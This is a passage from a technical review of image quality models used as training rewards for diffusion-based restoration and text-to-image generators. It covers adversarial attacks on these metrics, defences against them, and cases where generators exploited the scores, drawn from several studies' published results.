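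Many of the more robust models crop or shrink the picture first, which probably removes part of any fine pixel pattern. But a model can resist perturbations and still judge pictures badly, as MANIQA did in Hong and colleagues' test of flawed and clean images. The benchmark also used PSNR, SSIM and mean squared error to estimate visible damage, with no human check, so some of the gains may come from changes that people would notice.

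Both studies are somewhat out of date. The four models that Zhang and colleagues attacked are from 2021 or earlier, and the 15 in the benchmark paper do not include the LAION predictor, MUSIQ, Q-Align or DeQA-Score. The researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University (MSU) who run the benchmark have since expanded it to more than 40 image and video metrics, with 23 added in September 2024. Its leaderboard has separate sections for universal and per-image attacks, which is more informative than an average in which gains and losses cancel.

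### Why tiny changes add up

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, derive how far a small perturbation can move a score. If no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{largest change in score} \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel. The sum, called the gradient norm, adds up the slopes of the score with respect to all the colour values, ignoring their signs.

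The individual slopes can be tiny. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour-channel values. If each can move by 4/255 of its range, raising the score by 20 points out of 100 takes an average slope of only 0.0085.

Random noise changes quality scores far less than adversarial perturbations do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* that noise strong enough to make an image classifier err 92.6% of the time moved HyperIQA's quality score by an average of 2.09 points out of 100.

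They then showed that a search can succeed without gradients if it starts from fine texture taken from natural photographs instead of noise. Their method adjusts this texture using only the model's scores, up to 8,000 per image, to raise the scores of low-scoring images and lower those of high-scoring ones. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on Ghadiyaram and Bovik's photographs.

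| Model | Before | After score-only search |
|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.854 | 0.406 |
| DBCNN | 0.813 | 0.115 |
| SFA | 0.805 | 0.337 |
| CONTRIQUE | 0.714 | 0.067 |

The changes stayed below visibility thresholds calculated from a formula, but no viewers confirmed those thresholds. Still, the result weakens any claim that hiding a quality model's gradient makes it safe. GRPO also learns from scores alone, though it typically scores a small group of different images per prompt rather than thousands of versions of the same image.

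### Patterns that work on many images or models

Of these attacks, a universal pattern is closest to what a generator might learn, since a generator uses the same weights to produce every image. A single pattern can work on many images and on models it was not trained against. Liu and colleagues added a pattern trained against PaQ-2-PiQ to photographs and scored them with four other models. Correlations with human ratings fell from 0.899 to 0.736 for HyperIQA, from 0.876 to 0.773 for MANIQA, and by similar amounts for DBCNN and Linearity.

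A pattern made to fool one quality model doesn't always fool another. When Yang and colleagues tried a PaQ-2-PiQ pattern on CONTRIQUE, the correlation on Ghadiyaram and Bovik's photographs went from 0.714 to 0.720. The pattern was also fairly strong, and quite possibly visible to viewers, with an average SSIM of 0.65 on those photographs, where 1 means identical.

Perturbations made for a single image transfer less well to other models. Zhang and colleagues tested each of their four models on the images that had fooled the other three. The correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.72 in 47 of the 48 combinations of models and full-reference metrics, and was 0.61 in the other. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the models are. Yang and colleagues found that perturbations made with a ResNet-50 network raised SFA's average error from 9 to 22 points, which they attribute to SFA's use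 of a similar network.

This matters for the choice of a held-out metric, a measure used to judge the trained generator but not to train it. If training finds a pattern specific to the reward model, an unrelated quality model probably won't score it higher, and the gap between the two scores will reveal the problem. A held-out model built on the same network as the reward may well score it higher too. Even an unrelated model doesn't help when the generator exploits a cue, such as sharpness, that most quality models learned from the same human ratings, because all of them could reward it.

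Attacks also differ in whether they change the ranking of images or only the level of their scores. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that adding 10 to 20 points to every image's score barely affects rank correlation. They therefore chose target scores that would scramble the order of a whole set of images, then perturbed each image towards its target. This drove the Spearman correlation below zero for all four models they attacked (DBCNN, HyperIQA, MANIQA and LIQE).

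GRPO is also unaffected by a constant shift in scores, because it subtracts the group's average score. A pattern that adds 15 points to every image in a group does not change any image's advantage, so training reinforces the pattern only while some images have more of it than others. Reward backpropagation does not subtract the average and can keep strengthening a pattern that every image already has.

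### Defences and what they cost

If the sum of the slopes determines the damage, one remedy is to train the quality model to have gentler slopes. Liu and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{IQA}} + \lambda \left(\frac{f(x + h\,d) - f(x)}{h}\right)^2, \qquad d = \text{sign}(\nabla_x f(x))$$

The fraction estimates the gradient norm from one small step of size $h$ in the worst direction. The table shows the effect on Ghadiyaram and Bovik's photographs, with the undefended model's value first in each cell. The attack is a single gradient step. The last column is the root-mean-square change in score on a 100-point scale.

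| Model | Correlation, clean images | Correlation, attacked images | Score change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 0.021 → 0.810 | 19.2 → 7.9 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | −0.318 → 0.200 | 32.8 → 19.1 |
| Linearity | 0.832 → 0.820 | −0.375 → −0.347 | 48.1 → 37.0 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 0.417 → 0.772 | 15.5 → 6.6 |

This is a worthwhile trade-off for HyperIQA and MANIQA, but Linearity remained useless under attack even with the defence. Under the stronger search by Zhang and colleagues, its scores moved by 116 points without the defence and 81 with it. Human ratings span only 100 points, but a model's scores can move further than that if its output has no upper limit.

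In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) change the network itself by inserting an orthogonal layer. This layer preserves the distance between any two inputs, so it cannot amplify a perturbation, although the layers around it still can. They then remove 10% of the weights and retrain briefly. They compare this method with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training, which adds attacked images with adjusted ratings to the training set. Each cell in the table below gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings on KonIQ-10k, followed by the score gain from an eight-step attack, accumulated over a range of perturbation strengths.

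| Model | No defence | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Orthogonal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 0.926 / 1.821 | 0.904 / 1.479 | 0.855 / 1.373 | 0.921 / 1.481 |
| KonCept | 0.915 / 1.190 | 0.794 / 0.250 | 0.815 / 0.078 | 0.884 / 0.534 |
| TReS | 0.918 / 1.086 | 0.887 / 0.748 | 0.886 / 1.085 | 0.919 / 1.084 |

Meleshin and colleagues report that their method reduces accuracy by under 1%. That is true for Linearity and TReS, but KonCept lost over 3%, and TReS gained almost no protection against this attack. On KonCept, adversarial training removed over 90% of the score gain but lowered the correlation from 0.915 to 0.815. The orthogonal layer also slowed scoring. Before the team removed any weights, it nearly tripled the time Linearity took to score the test set.

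Purification cleans an image before the quality model scores it, without changing the model. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 purification methods against 10 attacks on the quality model Linearity. One of the best was DiffPure followed by sharpening. DiffPure adds a little noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, and sharpening then reduces the blur this causes. Averaged over clean and attacked images together, the score after this treatment differed from the clean image's original score by 8%.

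But the correlation between those two sets of scores was only 0.75, so the treatment changes the ranking of pictures considerably. This is to be expected, because a technical quality model is supposed to detect noise and blur, and a purifier that removes noise from a picture also hides a real fault. DiffPure is also slow, processing about 3 images per second on an A100 GPU. Purifying the 64,000 images of a modest training run would take nearly six hours.

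Flipping the picture brought scores slightly closer to their original values than DiffPure with sharpening did, and took almost no computation. But Gushchin and colleagues note that an attacker could easily allow for the flip. They had built their attacks against the undefended model. The MSU benchmark of defences likewise ranks purification methods in a "non-adaptive" setting, where the attack ignores the defence. Reward training is adaptive by nature, because if a developer puts a purifier in front of the quality model, the generator trains on the score they produce together and can learn whatever raises it.

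### What carries over to training a generator

None of these studies trained a generator on the models they attacked, so applying their results to training requires an argument. The perturbation search can set every pixel as it likes. A generator can only change its weights $\theta$, and a small change $\Delta\theta$ moves the score by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_x f(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

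When a generator is trained on a quality model's score, the gradient for its weights is the product of two factors. The first is the score's gradient with respect to the pixels, which adversarial attacks exploit, and the second describes which pixel changes the generator can make. The product is small if the decoder cannot produce the pixel patterns that raise the score fastest. Because all prompts share the same weights, a perturbation tailored to one image also rarely helps.

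Steep slopes are therefore a warning about a reward, but not proof that a generator will exploit it. Gentle slopes give a firmer guarantee, though a narrow one: no small change to the image can raise the score much, whatever the generator. Large changes are another matter. A score that rises slowly and steadily with sharpness has no steep slope anywhere, and it still favours a badly over-sharpened picture. The gradient penalty would not correct that. (Kim and Sim flatten the reward during generator training instead, and the same limit should apply.)

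The benchmark's ranking is a weak guide to choosing a reward, because the size of a model's score gain under attack does not carry over to reward training. The attacks are limited to changes people can barely see, whereas reward training has no such limit unless the developer adds one, and it can continue for thousands of steps. A model whose score rises by only 0.1 under attack might be fooled far more by a visible change of style, and FPR's huge gains might depend on patterns that no generator would produce.

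Zhang and colleagues also ran a test without the distance term, which is nearer to unrestrained reward training. They maximized each model's score alone, and all four models gave higher scores to pictures with obvious, unpleasant distortions. The search could still change the pixels freely, and this freedom mattered in the later experiment with LIQE, where searching over Stable Diffusion's starting noise improved the photograph but a free pixel search damaged it. Restricting the system does not always prevent such damage, however. Antsiferova and colleagues give the example of video encoders, which can only choose how to compress a film. Some have a mode that tunes compression to raise VMAF, a learned full-reference metric, and earlier studies found that this can make the video look worse.

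## Training photo-restoration models on quality scores

Photo restoration is the most direct test of a quality model as a reward. There is usually no user's request to satisfy, so developers can train on a quality score alone, and they can often check the result against a true image. Most of the experiments are on super-resolution, in which a model takes a small, degraded photograph and produces a larger version, typically four times as wide and as high. To get a true image for comparison, researchers either start with a sharp photograph and degrade it, or photograph the same scene at two focal lengths. The small photograph contains little of the fine detail, so the model has to invent most of it, which gives it many ways to raise the quality score with detail that was never in the scene.

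### Three super-resolution models trained on CLIP-IQA

In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) further trained three diffusion-based super-resolution models (DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR) with CLIP-IQA as the reward, using ReFL, a form of reward backpropagation. The table shows the results on RealSR, a set of real photographs with true high-resolution versions. Higher is better in every column except LPIPS.

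| Model | CLIP-IQA (the reward) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | 0.586 → 0.592 | 68.34 → 67.12 | 0.653 → 0.634 | 4.03 → 3.91 | 0.347 → 0.361 |
| SeeSR | 0.577 → 0.584 | 69.68 → 68.23 | 0.643 → 0.628 | 4.12 → 4.00 | 0.299 → 0.314 |
| DiT4SR | 0.550 → 0.596 | 68.07 → 66.79 | 0.661 → 0.642 | 3.98 → 3.86 | 0.319 → 0.332 |

In all 12 combinations of model and test set, CLIP-IQA rose while MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE fell. LPIPS also worsened in all six combinations where Liu and colleagues report it.

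However, the losses are small. MUSIQ fell by between 0.8 and 1.5 points on a scale of about 100. The 12 combinations come from only three trained models, and the table gives no spread across repeated runs. Some LIQE figures also look doubtful. DiffBIR has the same values on two different test sets, 4.003 before training and 3.889 after, which may be a copying error.

A bigger problem is that three of the four measures that got worse are no-reference models, including MANIQA, which had failed Hong and colleagues' test of flawed and clean images. The gain in CLIP-IQA did not carry over to these other quality models, but people might still have liked the pictures. The fourth measure, LPIPS, compares the output with the true image, but it also penalizes plausible detail that differs from the original. Liu and colleagues print examples with local artifacts and a "painterly" look, but the comparisons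 they report from their viewer study cover only a model trained on their own improved reward. They do not report whether viewers preferred the CLIP-IQA-trained models to the same models before that training.

The team also trained DiT4SR on CLIP-IQA in three different ways and tested the results on RealLQ250, a set of low-quality photographs.

| Training method | CLIP-IQA | MANIQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
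| None | 0.578 | 0.632 | 4.356 |
| ReFL | 0.583 | 0.615 | 4.234 |
| DPO | 0.591 | 0.608 | 4.123 |
| GRPO | 0.589 | 0.602 | 4.056 |

ReFL, which uses the quality model's gradient, did less damage than DPO and GRPO, which don't. The paper doesn't say whether the three runs had the same amount of training, so this is only weak evidence that the gradient wasn't the main cause. But DPO and GRPO clearly caused the problem without the gradient, which suggests that the generator was exploiting a visible style and not a faint pixel pattern that only a gradient could find.

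### When the other quality models go up too

A year earlier, *RFSR* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also trained super-resolution models on CLIP-IQA and the preference model ImageReward. It applied these rewards only in the last 20% of the denoising steps, when the model adds fine detail. In the first 40%, a separate loss kept the coarse structure close to that of the true image. *RFSR* also penalized changes in style, measured by comparing the Gram matrices of the trained and original models' outputs. These matrices record how strongly different image features occur together.

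The table shows what happened to SeeSR on test pictures from DIV2K, a set of sharp photographs that the team degraded artificially.

| Measure | Before training | Trained with the style penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (part of the reward) | 0.699 | 0.794 | 0.896 |
| MANIQA | 0.509 | 0.595 | 0.662 |
| MUSIQ | 67.4 | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.15 | 5.27 | 5.36 |
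| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.406 |

Without the style penalty, the pictures looked like oil paintings and had strange lines running through them, but all four no-reference scores were at their highest. A developer who checked the results with MUSIQ, MANIQA and an aesthetic model would have chosen the worst version. Only LPIPS would have indicated a problem.

MUSIQ and MANIQA scores therefore rose in Sun and colleagues' study but fell in the other. Adding ImageReward doesn't explain the difference, because both scores still rose when Sun and colleagues used CLIP-IQA as the only reward, which they say tended to produce noise and incorrect textures. The structure loss and the style penalty may contribute, but no experiment isolates the cause. A fall in no-reference scores other than the reward is a useful warning, but a rise is weak evidence that the pictures improved.

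LPIPS can also miss invented details. When Sun and colleagues removed the loss on coarse structure, weeds appeared in a door frame, but average LPIPS rose only from 0.337 to 0.338. The average hardly changes when invented details cover a small part of a few pictures.

Even the full method, with both safeguards, made LPIPS worse in 11 of 12 comparisons across models and test sets. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because a better LPIPS doesn't always mean a better-looking picture. That is true, but their evidence that the pictures look better consists of examples they chose and scores from no-reference models, and the oil paintings also had high scores.

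### A reward that locates defects

Liu and colleagues blame the failure of CLIP-IQA on its single global score, which can hide local faults. Their replacement, FinPercep-RM, keeps CLIP-IQA's image network as an encoder and adds a decoder that draws a map of defects. The map $M$ has the same resolution as the picture, with values near 1 where the model detects a fault and near 0 elsewhere. The score then depends on the map:

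$$S = \text{MLP}\big(f \odot \text{resize}(M)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder's deepest features, $\odot$ is position-by-position multiplication, and the MLP is a small network that outputs one number. Multiplying by a value near 0 suppresses the features of areas that look clean, so the score comes mostly from the areas that look wrong. A mangled hand that covers 2% of a picture should therefore affect the score much more than it would in a plain average.

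To train the map, the team needed pictures with faults in known places. They made 30,000 of them, a dataset called FGR-30k, by swapping regions between good and bad versions of the same picture:

1. Collect sharp photographs from the internet and degrade them.
2. Restore the degraded copies with several existing diffusion-based models, which leave artifacts.
3. Cut a region out of a restored copy and paste it into the sharp photograph. Some regions are random shapes, and others follow the outline of an object.
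4. Compute the correct map from two differences between the composite and the sharp photograph, one in pixel values and one in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network.

FinPercep-RM learns to reproduce these maps. It also learns to score the sharp photograph above the composite, and the composite above the fully restored copy. Another loss keeps its score for the sharp photograph close to CLIP-IQA's, so the scale doesn't drift.

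When a generator trained on the finished FinPercep-RM from the start, the reward oscillated and training was unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore built the reward model in stages. The generator trains first on plain CLIP-IQA, then on a version with a small decoder, then on versions with progressively more parameters.

With this reward, every measure improved over the starting model in all 12 combinations of model and test set. On RealSR, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score rose from 68.07 to 70.89 and its LPIPS improved from 0.319 to 0.302. Viewers preferred the newly trained DiT4SR to the original in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. These results are good evidence that the new reward helps, but the viewers did not see the CLIP-IQA version, so their preferences don't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing CLIP-IQA.

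It is also hard to tell which part of the remedy works, because FinPercep-RM both trains on generators' faults and makes the score depend on where they are. A useful comparison would be plain CLIP-IQA retrained to rank the FGR-30k pictures, with no map, but the paper doesn't include one. It does include these variants, tested with DiT4SR on RealLQ250:

| Variant | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.83 | 0.632 |
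| Full method | 73.46 | 0.658 |
| Correct maps computed from pixel differences only | 72.12 | 0.638 |
| Map and global score combined only by a weighted sum | 72.33 | 0.650 |
| No staged training | 71.98 | 0.645 |

Removing the staged training eliminates nearly all of the gain in MUSIQ and about half of the gain in MANIQA, so the defect map alone contributed less than the headline results suggest. Every variant still scored higher than the starting model, whereas the model trained on CLIP-IQA scored lower.

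FGR-30k contains no human ratings. Its maps mark any difference from the sharp photograph as a defect, so a brick wall with a different but believable pattern counts as damaged. Because all the artifacts come from existing restoration models, a generator trained for long enough might produce new ones that the reward model wasn't trained on.

### Adding a comparison with the true image

FinPercep-RM is trained on true images but can score a picture without one. Several other teams include the comparison with the true image directly in the reward.

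In *RealSR-R1*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested full-reference and no-reference measures separately. Their model restores a photograph in steps, describing the contents in words as it goes, and they train it with GRPO on three attempts per photograph. They kept the rewards for the written part fixed and varied the reward for the restored picture. One version combined four full-reference metrics (PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS), and another combined four no-reference models (CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, MUSIQ and TOPIQ). The version they adopted uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, which receives the degraded input and all three attempts, and rates the attempts for quality, realism and consistency.

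| Reward for the restored picture | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MANIQA | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.443 | 0.680 | 0.783 |
| Full-reference metrics | 0.430 | 0.367 | 0.658 | 0.763 |
| No-reference models | 0.360 | 0.478 | 0.687 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.396 | 0.412 | 0.686 | 0.809 |

Models trained on no-reference quality scores produced pictures further from the true images than models trained with no picture reward. Training on full-reference metrics improved fidelity but lowered quality scores. Training with Qwen2.5-VL as the judge improved all four measures. It may have helped that Qwen2.5-VL could compare each attempt with the degraded input, which can rule out some invented details even when no true image is available. However, Qiao and colleagues did not test the same judge without the input, and their viewer study compared the finished model with other methods,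 not with versions trained on other rewards.

*Hallucination Score* (2025) measures invented content directly. GPT-4o receives the low-resolution input, the restored picture and the true image, and scores the restoration from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). Eleven people rated 276 restored pictures on the same scale, and GPT-4o's scores differed from the group's average by about as much as individual people's did. Across pictures restored by four models, the hallucination score had a Spearman correlation of −0.23 with MUSIQ, meaning that pictures with higher MUSIQ scores tended to contain slightly more invented content.

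The same paper trains SeeSR by reward backpropagation with different amounts of MUSIQ in the reward:

$$r = \cos\big(g(x),\, g(y)\big) + \lambda \cdot \cos\big(\text{MUSIQ}(x),\, \text{MUSIQ}(y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the restored image, $y$ is the true image, and $g$ extracts features with the image network DINOv2. The cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1, so the MUSIQ term presumably uses internal features or the raw score. In some runs, the team replaced the DINOv2 term with plain pixel error. The table shows the results on 3,000 artificially degraded images.

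| Reward | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Hallucination score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| DINOv2 features | 23.51 | 0.251 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINOv2 features, MUSIQ at λ = 0.05 | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| DINOv2 features, MUSIQ at λ = 0.1 | 22.81 | 0.266 | 73.4 | 3.61 |
| Pixel error | 25.94 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Pixel error, MUSIQ at λ = 0.001 | 26.08 | 0.446 | 51.0 | 3.38 |
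| Pixel error, MUSIQ at λ = 0.005 | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

The model in the bottom row has the highest MUSIQ score in the table and a better PSNR than the original SeeSR, so a developer who checked only one no-reference and one full-reference measure would have approved it. But its hallucination score is by far the worst. PSNR did not reveal the problem because it depends on the average squared error over all pixels. Compared with training on pixel error alone, adding MUSIQ at this weight increased the squared error by only about 7% while raising MUSIQ by 31 points. The generator probably covered a blurry picture, which has a low pixel error, with false texture that added little to that error.

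With DINOv2 features, MUSIQ did much less harm. At λ = 0.05, the model beat the original SeeSR on every measure except PSNR. Anchoring the reward to the true image can evidently work, but whether it does depends on the similarity measure. GPT-4o supplied all the hallucination scores for the trained models, so this conclusion relies on GPT-4o still agreeing with people on a new kind of picture.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DP²O-SR*, spread the reward over nine measures, three full-reference and six no-reference. Their method generates several restorations of each photograph from different starting noise. It rescales each measure so that the worst restoration in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then takes an average in which each kind of measure counts for half:

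$$R = \frac{0.5}{3}\sum_{\text{full-ref.}} \bar{s} + \frac{0.5}{6}\sum_{\text{no-ref.}} \bar{s}$$

DPO then trains the model on pairs of restorations, with the high-scoring one as the winner and the low-scoring one as the loser. In the paper's example pictures, training on the full-reference half alone smoothed away detail, and training on the no-reference half alone added invented detail.

The rescaling magnifies trivial differences, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. Wu and colleagues partly compensate by giving more weight to groups whose average rewards vary widely. After rescaling, wide variation mostly means that the nine measures agree about which restorations are better, so training concentrates on those groups.

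The reward gave equal weight to no-reference and full-reference metrics, but the no-reference scores improved more consistently, presumably because they are easier to raise. On artificially degraded test pictures, all six no-reference scores improved for both trained models, which have 0.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Of the three full-reference metrics, LPIPS and TOPIQ-FR improved slightly, but A-FINE got worse for both models. PSNR, which was not part of the reward, fell from 22.46 to 21.48 for the smaller model and stayed the same for the larger one.

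Another option is to have people, rather than quality models, choose the preferred images. *DSPO* (2025) trains a super-resolution model this way, and human annotators preferred its results in an average of 73.6% of comparisons on DRealSR and 75.6% on RealSR. The experiments with CLIP-IQA did not include human comparisons of this kind.

### A favourable result on dark, rainy and blurred photographs

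The strongest case for quality rewards comes from other kinds of restoration. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025) worked on brightening dark photographs and removing rain and blur. They took diffusion-based models already trained to reproduce true images and trained them further by reinforcement learning, with DeQA-Score as the reward.

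The supervised training continued alongside. For each picture $i$ in a batch, the method measures the distance between the output and the true image, and divides it by the largest distance in the batch to get a weight $w_i$. The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \big[(1 - w_i)\,L_{\text{supervised},i} + w_i\,L_{\text{reward},i}\big] + L_{\text{KL}}$$

If three pictures have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their reward weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The model trains on the reward alone for the worst picture in each batch, and mostly on the true image for pictures that are already close to it. Xu and colleagues reason that supervised training has stopped making progress on the hard pictures, so the reward can push the model in a new direction, and supervised training can then refine the details.

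The table gives results for DiffBIR on LOL-real, a set of dark photographs paired with well-lit versions. FID measures how much a set of outputs differs from a set of real images, and lower is better.

| Further training | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 0.114 | 88.6 |
| Supervised, with extra weight on hard pictures | 17.35 | 0.099 | 80.7 |
| Distance to the true image as reward | 18.54 | 0.119 | 81.2 |
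| CLIP-IQA as reward | 21.51 | 0.092 | 70.8 |
| Q-Align as reward | 22.04 | 0.086 | 66.9 |
| DeQA-Score as reward | 22.11 | 0.085 | 64.6 |

A reward from a quality model that never received the true image brought the outputs much closer to that image than a reward based on distance from it did. The distance reward improved PSNR and FID but made LPIPS slightly worse. On artificially darkened photographs, it improved all three a little. Xu and colleagues suggest that the distance reward adds little because it repeats what supervised training has already taught the restoration model.

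This evidence is better in one respect than most super-resolution results, because every measure in the table compares the outputs with real images and none is a quality model like the reward. But the example is the most favorable one in the paper. Xu and colleagues tested eight restoration models on LOL-real. For DiffBIR, using DeQA-Score added 4.8 decibels of PSNR over supervised training with extra weight on hard pictures, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for the other seven. In some cases, supervised training produced most of the gain. It raised StableSR's PSNR from 20.39 to 21.68, and the reward brought it to 22.47.

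The gains on rain and blur are similar in size. DiffBIR improved from 27.99 to 29.76 on GoPro, a set of motion-blurred photographs, and from 27.04 to 28.15 on average across five sets with rain. The paper gives no results for extra supervised training alone on these tasks, so part of the improvement may not come from the quality model.

Xu and colleagues also collected quality ratings for the trained restoration model's outputs, retrained the quality model on those ratings and repeated the reinforcement learning. This raised PSNR on LOL-real from 22.11 to 23.37. The improvement fits the hypothesis that quality models fail partly because they lack rated examples of a generator's own faults.

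### Why the results differ

DeQA-Score is a far larger and more accurate model than CLIP-IQA, but Xu and colleagues' results largely rule this out as the reason their reward worked and Liu and colleagues' did not. In the same set-up, CLIP-IQA improved dark photographs by 4.6 decibels, nearly nine-tenths of the gain from DeQA-Score, although it had made super-resolution worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

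The supervised training is a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues describe no supervised loss alongside the CLIP-IQA reward, so nothing in their account kept the generator's output close to the true image. But keeping the output close isn't sufficient. Sun and colleagues did so for the coarse structure, and LPIPS still tended to get worse. In *Hallucination Score*, using pixel error for this purpose allowed the worst hallucinations in the table. Xu and colleagues removed the weights $w_i$, which lowered PSNR from 22.11 to 20.89, but they don't specify how much supervised training that version kept, so the result isn't a clean test of the reward alone.

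The task probably matters most. A PSNR of 16.89 means a typical error of about 36 brightness levels out of 255, and 22.11 means about 20. Errors that large on dark photographs are likely to come mainly from wrong overall brightness and colour, which a quality model can detect without information about the scene. Quality models also learn to detect blur from rated photographs. A super-resolution model with a MUSIQ score near 70 has already removed most such faults. It still has to produce the right fine detail, which a no-reference model cannot identify.

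This matches the invented sharpness example, where following the score helps only while the pictures are too soft. Xu and colleagues' results fit this account, since the model with the lowest starting PSNR on LOL-real gained by far the most from the reward. But the comparison is across papers with different models, training code and test sets. To settle the question, someone would have to train one super-resolution model and one model that brightens dark photographs on CLIP-IQA, each with and without the supervised loss, and have viewers compare all four results with the models' original outputs.

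## Training image generators on quality scores

Researchers have no true image to compare a text-to-image generator's pictures with, and a prompt such as "a wolf" fits a photograph, an oil painting or a cartoon equally well. This makes it harder than in photo restoration to tell when pictures have become worse despite higher scores. Most researchers check the results with other automatic scores, and only a few have asked people.

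### The aesthetic predictor as the only reward

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the LAION aesthetic predictor to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. Their method, DDPO, treats every denoising step as a decision. It scores only the finished picture, compares its score with a running average for the same prompt, and makes the steps that led to better-than-average pictures more likely. It needs no gradient from the predictor, and these runs had no KL penalty.

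Training turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor scored 20,000 images. Scores also rose for animals outside the training list and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

The drawings probably reflect the ratings the predictor was trained on, since Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. Clark and colleagues found the same preference for artwork by trying various prompts, without any training. The prompt with the best aesthetic score asked for a stunning oil painting of the animal with cinematic lighting at golden hour.

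Whether the drawings count as reward hacking depends on what the user wanted. Someone who types "wolf" might be happy with a painting, but someone who needs a photograph for a field guide would not be. The predictor can't distinguish the two cases because it never receives the prompt.

Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the same predictor and animals by reward backpropagation. Their method, DRaFT, improved the pictures at first, then produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again. The score was 5.4 before training and about 7 after this collapse. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images, in a rerun that its developers supplied because their original aesthetic results came from faulty code. (The fault may also affect the figures for the wolf.)

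DDPO also collapses, so the gradient is not the only cause. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), which compares several methods on the aesthetic predictor, takes its example pictures for DDPO and DRaFT from the last checkpoint before significant collapse. Black and colleagues also picked their checkpoints by hand. The published pictures therefore show these generators shortly before the worst damage. That point could not have been identified from the aesthetic score, which was higher after the collapse than before.

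### Why the pictures became alike

One explanation is that the CLIP features with the highest aesthetic score are the same for every prompt. Training on this score alone would therefore push images of every animal towards the same picture, because the score doesn't reward keeping a lion different from a goose.

Clark and colleagues see the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), like Korbak and colleagues, instead attributes it to the goal of maximizing the expected reward, whatever the reward is. The disagreement is partly about words, since *Elucidating* uses "reward hacking" to mean that a generator produces only a small subset of its possible images. The reward still determines which images the generator produces after the collapse, and a better reward could at least leave it with good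 pictures that match their prompts.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the variety. One was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the aesthetic predictor each time it scores an image. The generator collapsed even with 95% switched off. *Elucidating* explains that dropout only replaces the original reward with another one for training to maximize. With the published LAION predictor, the new reward is nearly the same as the original. The predictor's layers are linear, so if dropout is applied to them with the usual rescaling, the average score over the random switch-offs equals the original score.

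The other attempt added a bonus for differences between images in the same batch, measured by Euclidean distance or LPIPS. A large LPIPS bonus made the images vary more, but they became overly stylized and their aesthetic scores fell. A generator can exploit this bonus too, because a strange texture in one image can give it a large LPIPS distance from another.

Both teams judged the aesthetic runs by the predictor's score and by example pictures. They had no viewer ratings, so their results don't show at what score the pictures stopped improving.

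### Training on fine detail and texture

Both teams also trained on a reward that measures little except fine detail. JPEG compresses noise and sharp edges poorly, so pictures full of them make large files. Black and colleagues rewarded large files, and the generator added high-frequency noise and hard edges until its output was noise with no recognizable animal. Clark and colleagues rewarded the difference between a picture and its compressed copy. When they trained for too long, strong texture covered the images and an octopus had more than eight arms.

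File size is a cruder measure than any quality model, but these runs show that a generator's prior does little to protect it during long training on a low-level cue. They also show that such a reward can damage anatomy as well as texture, since it doesn't penalize images for having more or fewer than eight arms.

Clark and colleagues also used training as a kind of adversarial attack. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that the object-recognition network ResNet-50 would classify its pictures for one prompt, such as "mouse", as "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Although the generator could not set pixels freely, it still learned to produce a cue that ResNet-50 relied on, in this case a visible texture. Some quality models, such as VSFA, also use ResNet-50's features, but the layers they add on top may use those features differently.

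A generator can still add excess detail when the reward takes the prompt into account. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on a weighted mixture of scores from two preference models (PickScore and HPSv2) and the aesthetic predictor, and it sometimes produced detailed pictures when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

### MANIQA as part of a mixed reward

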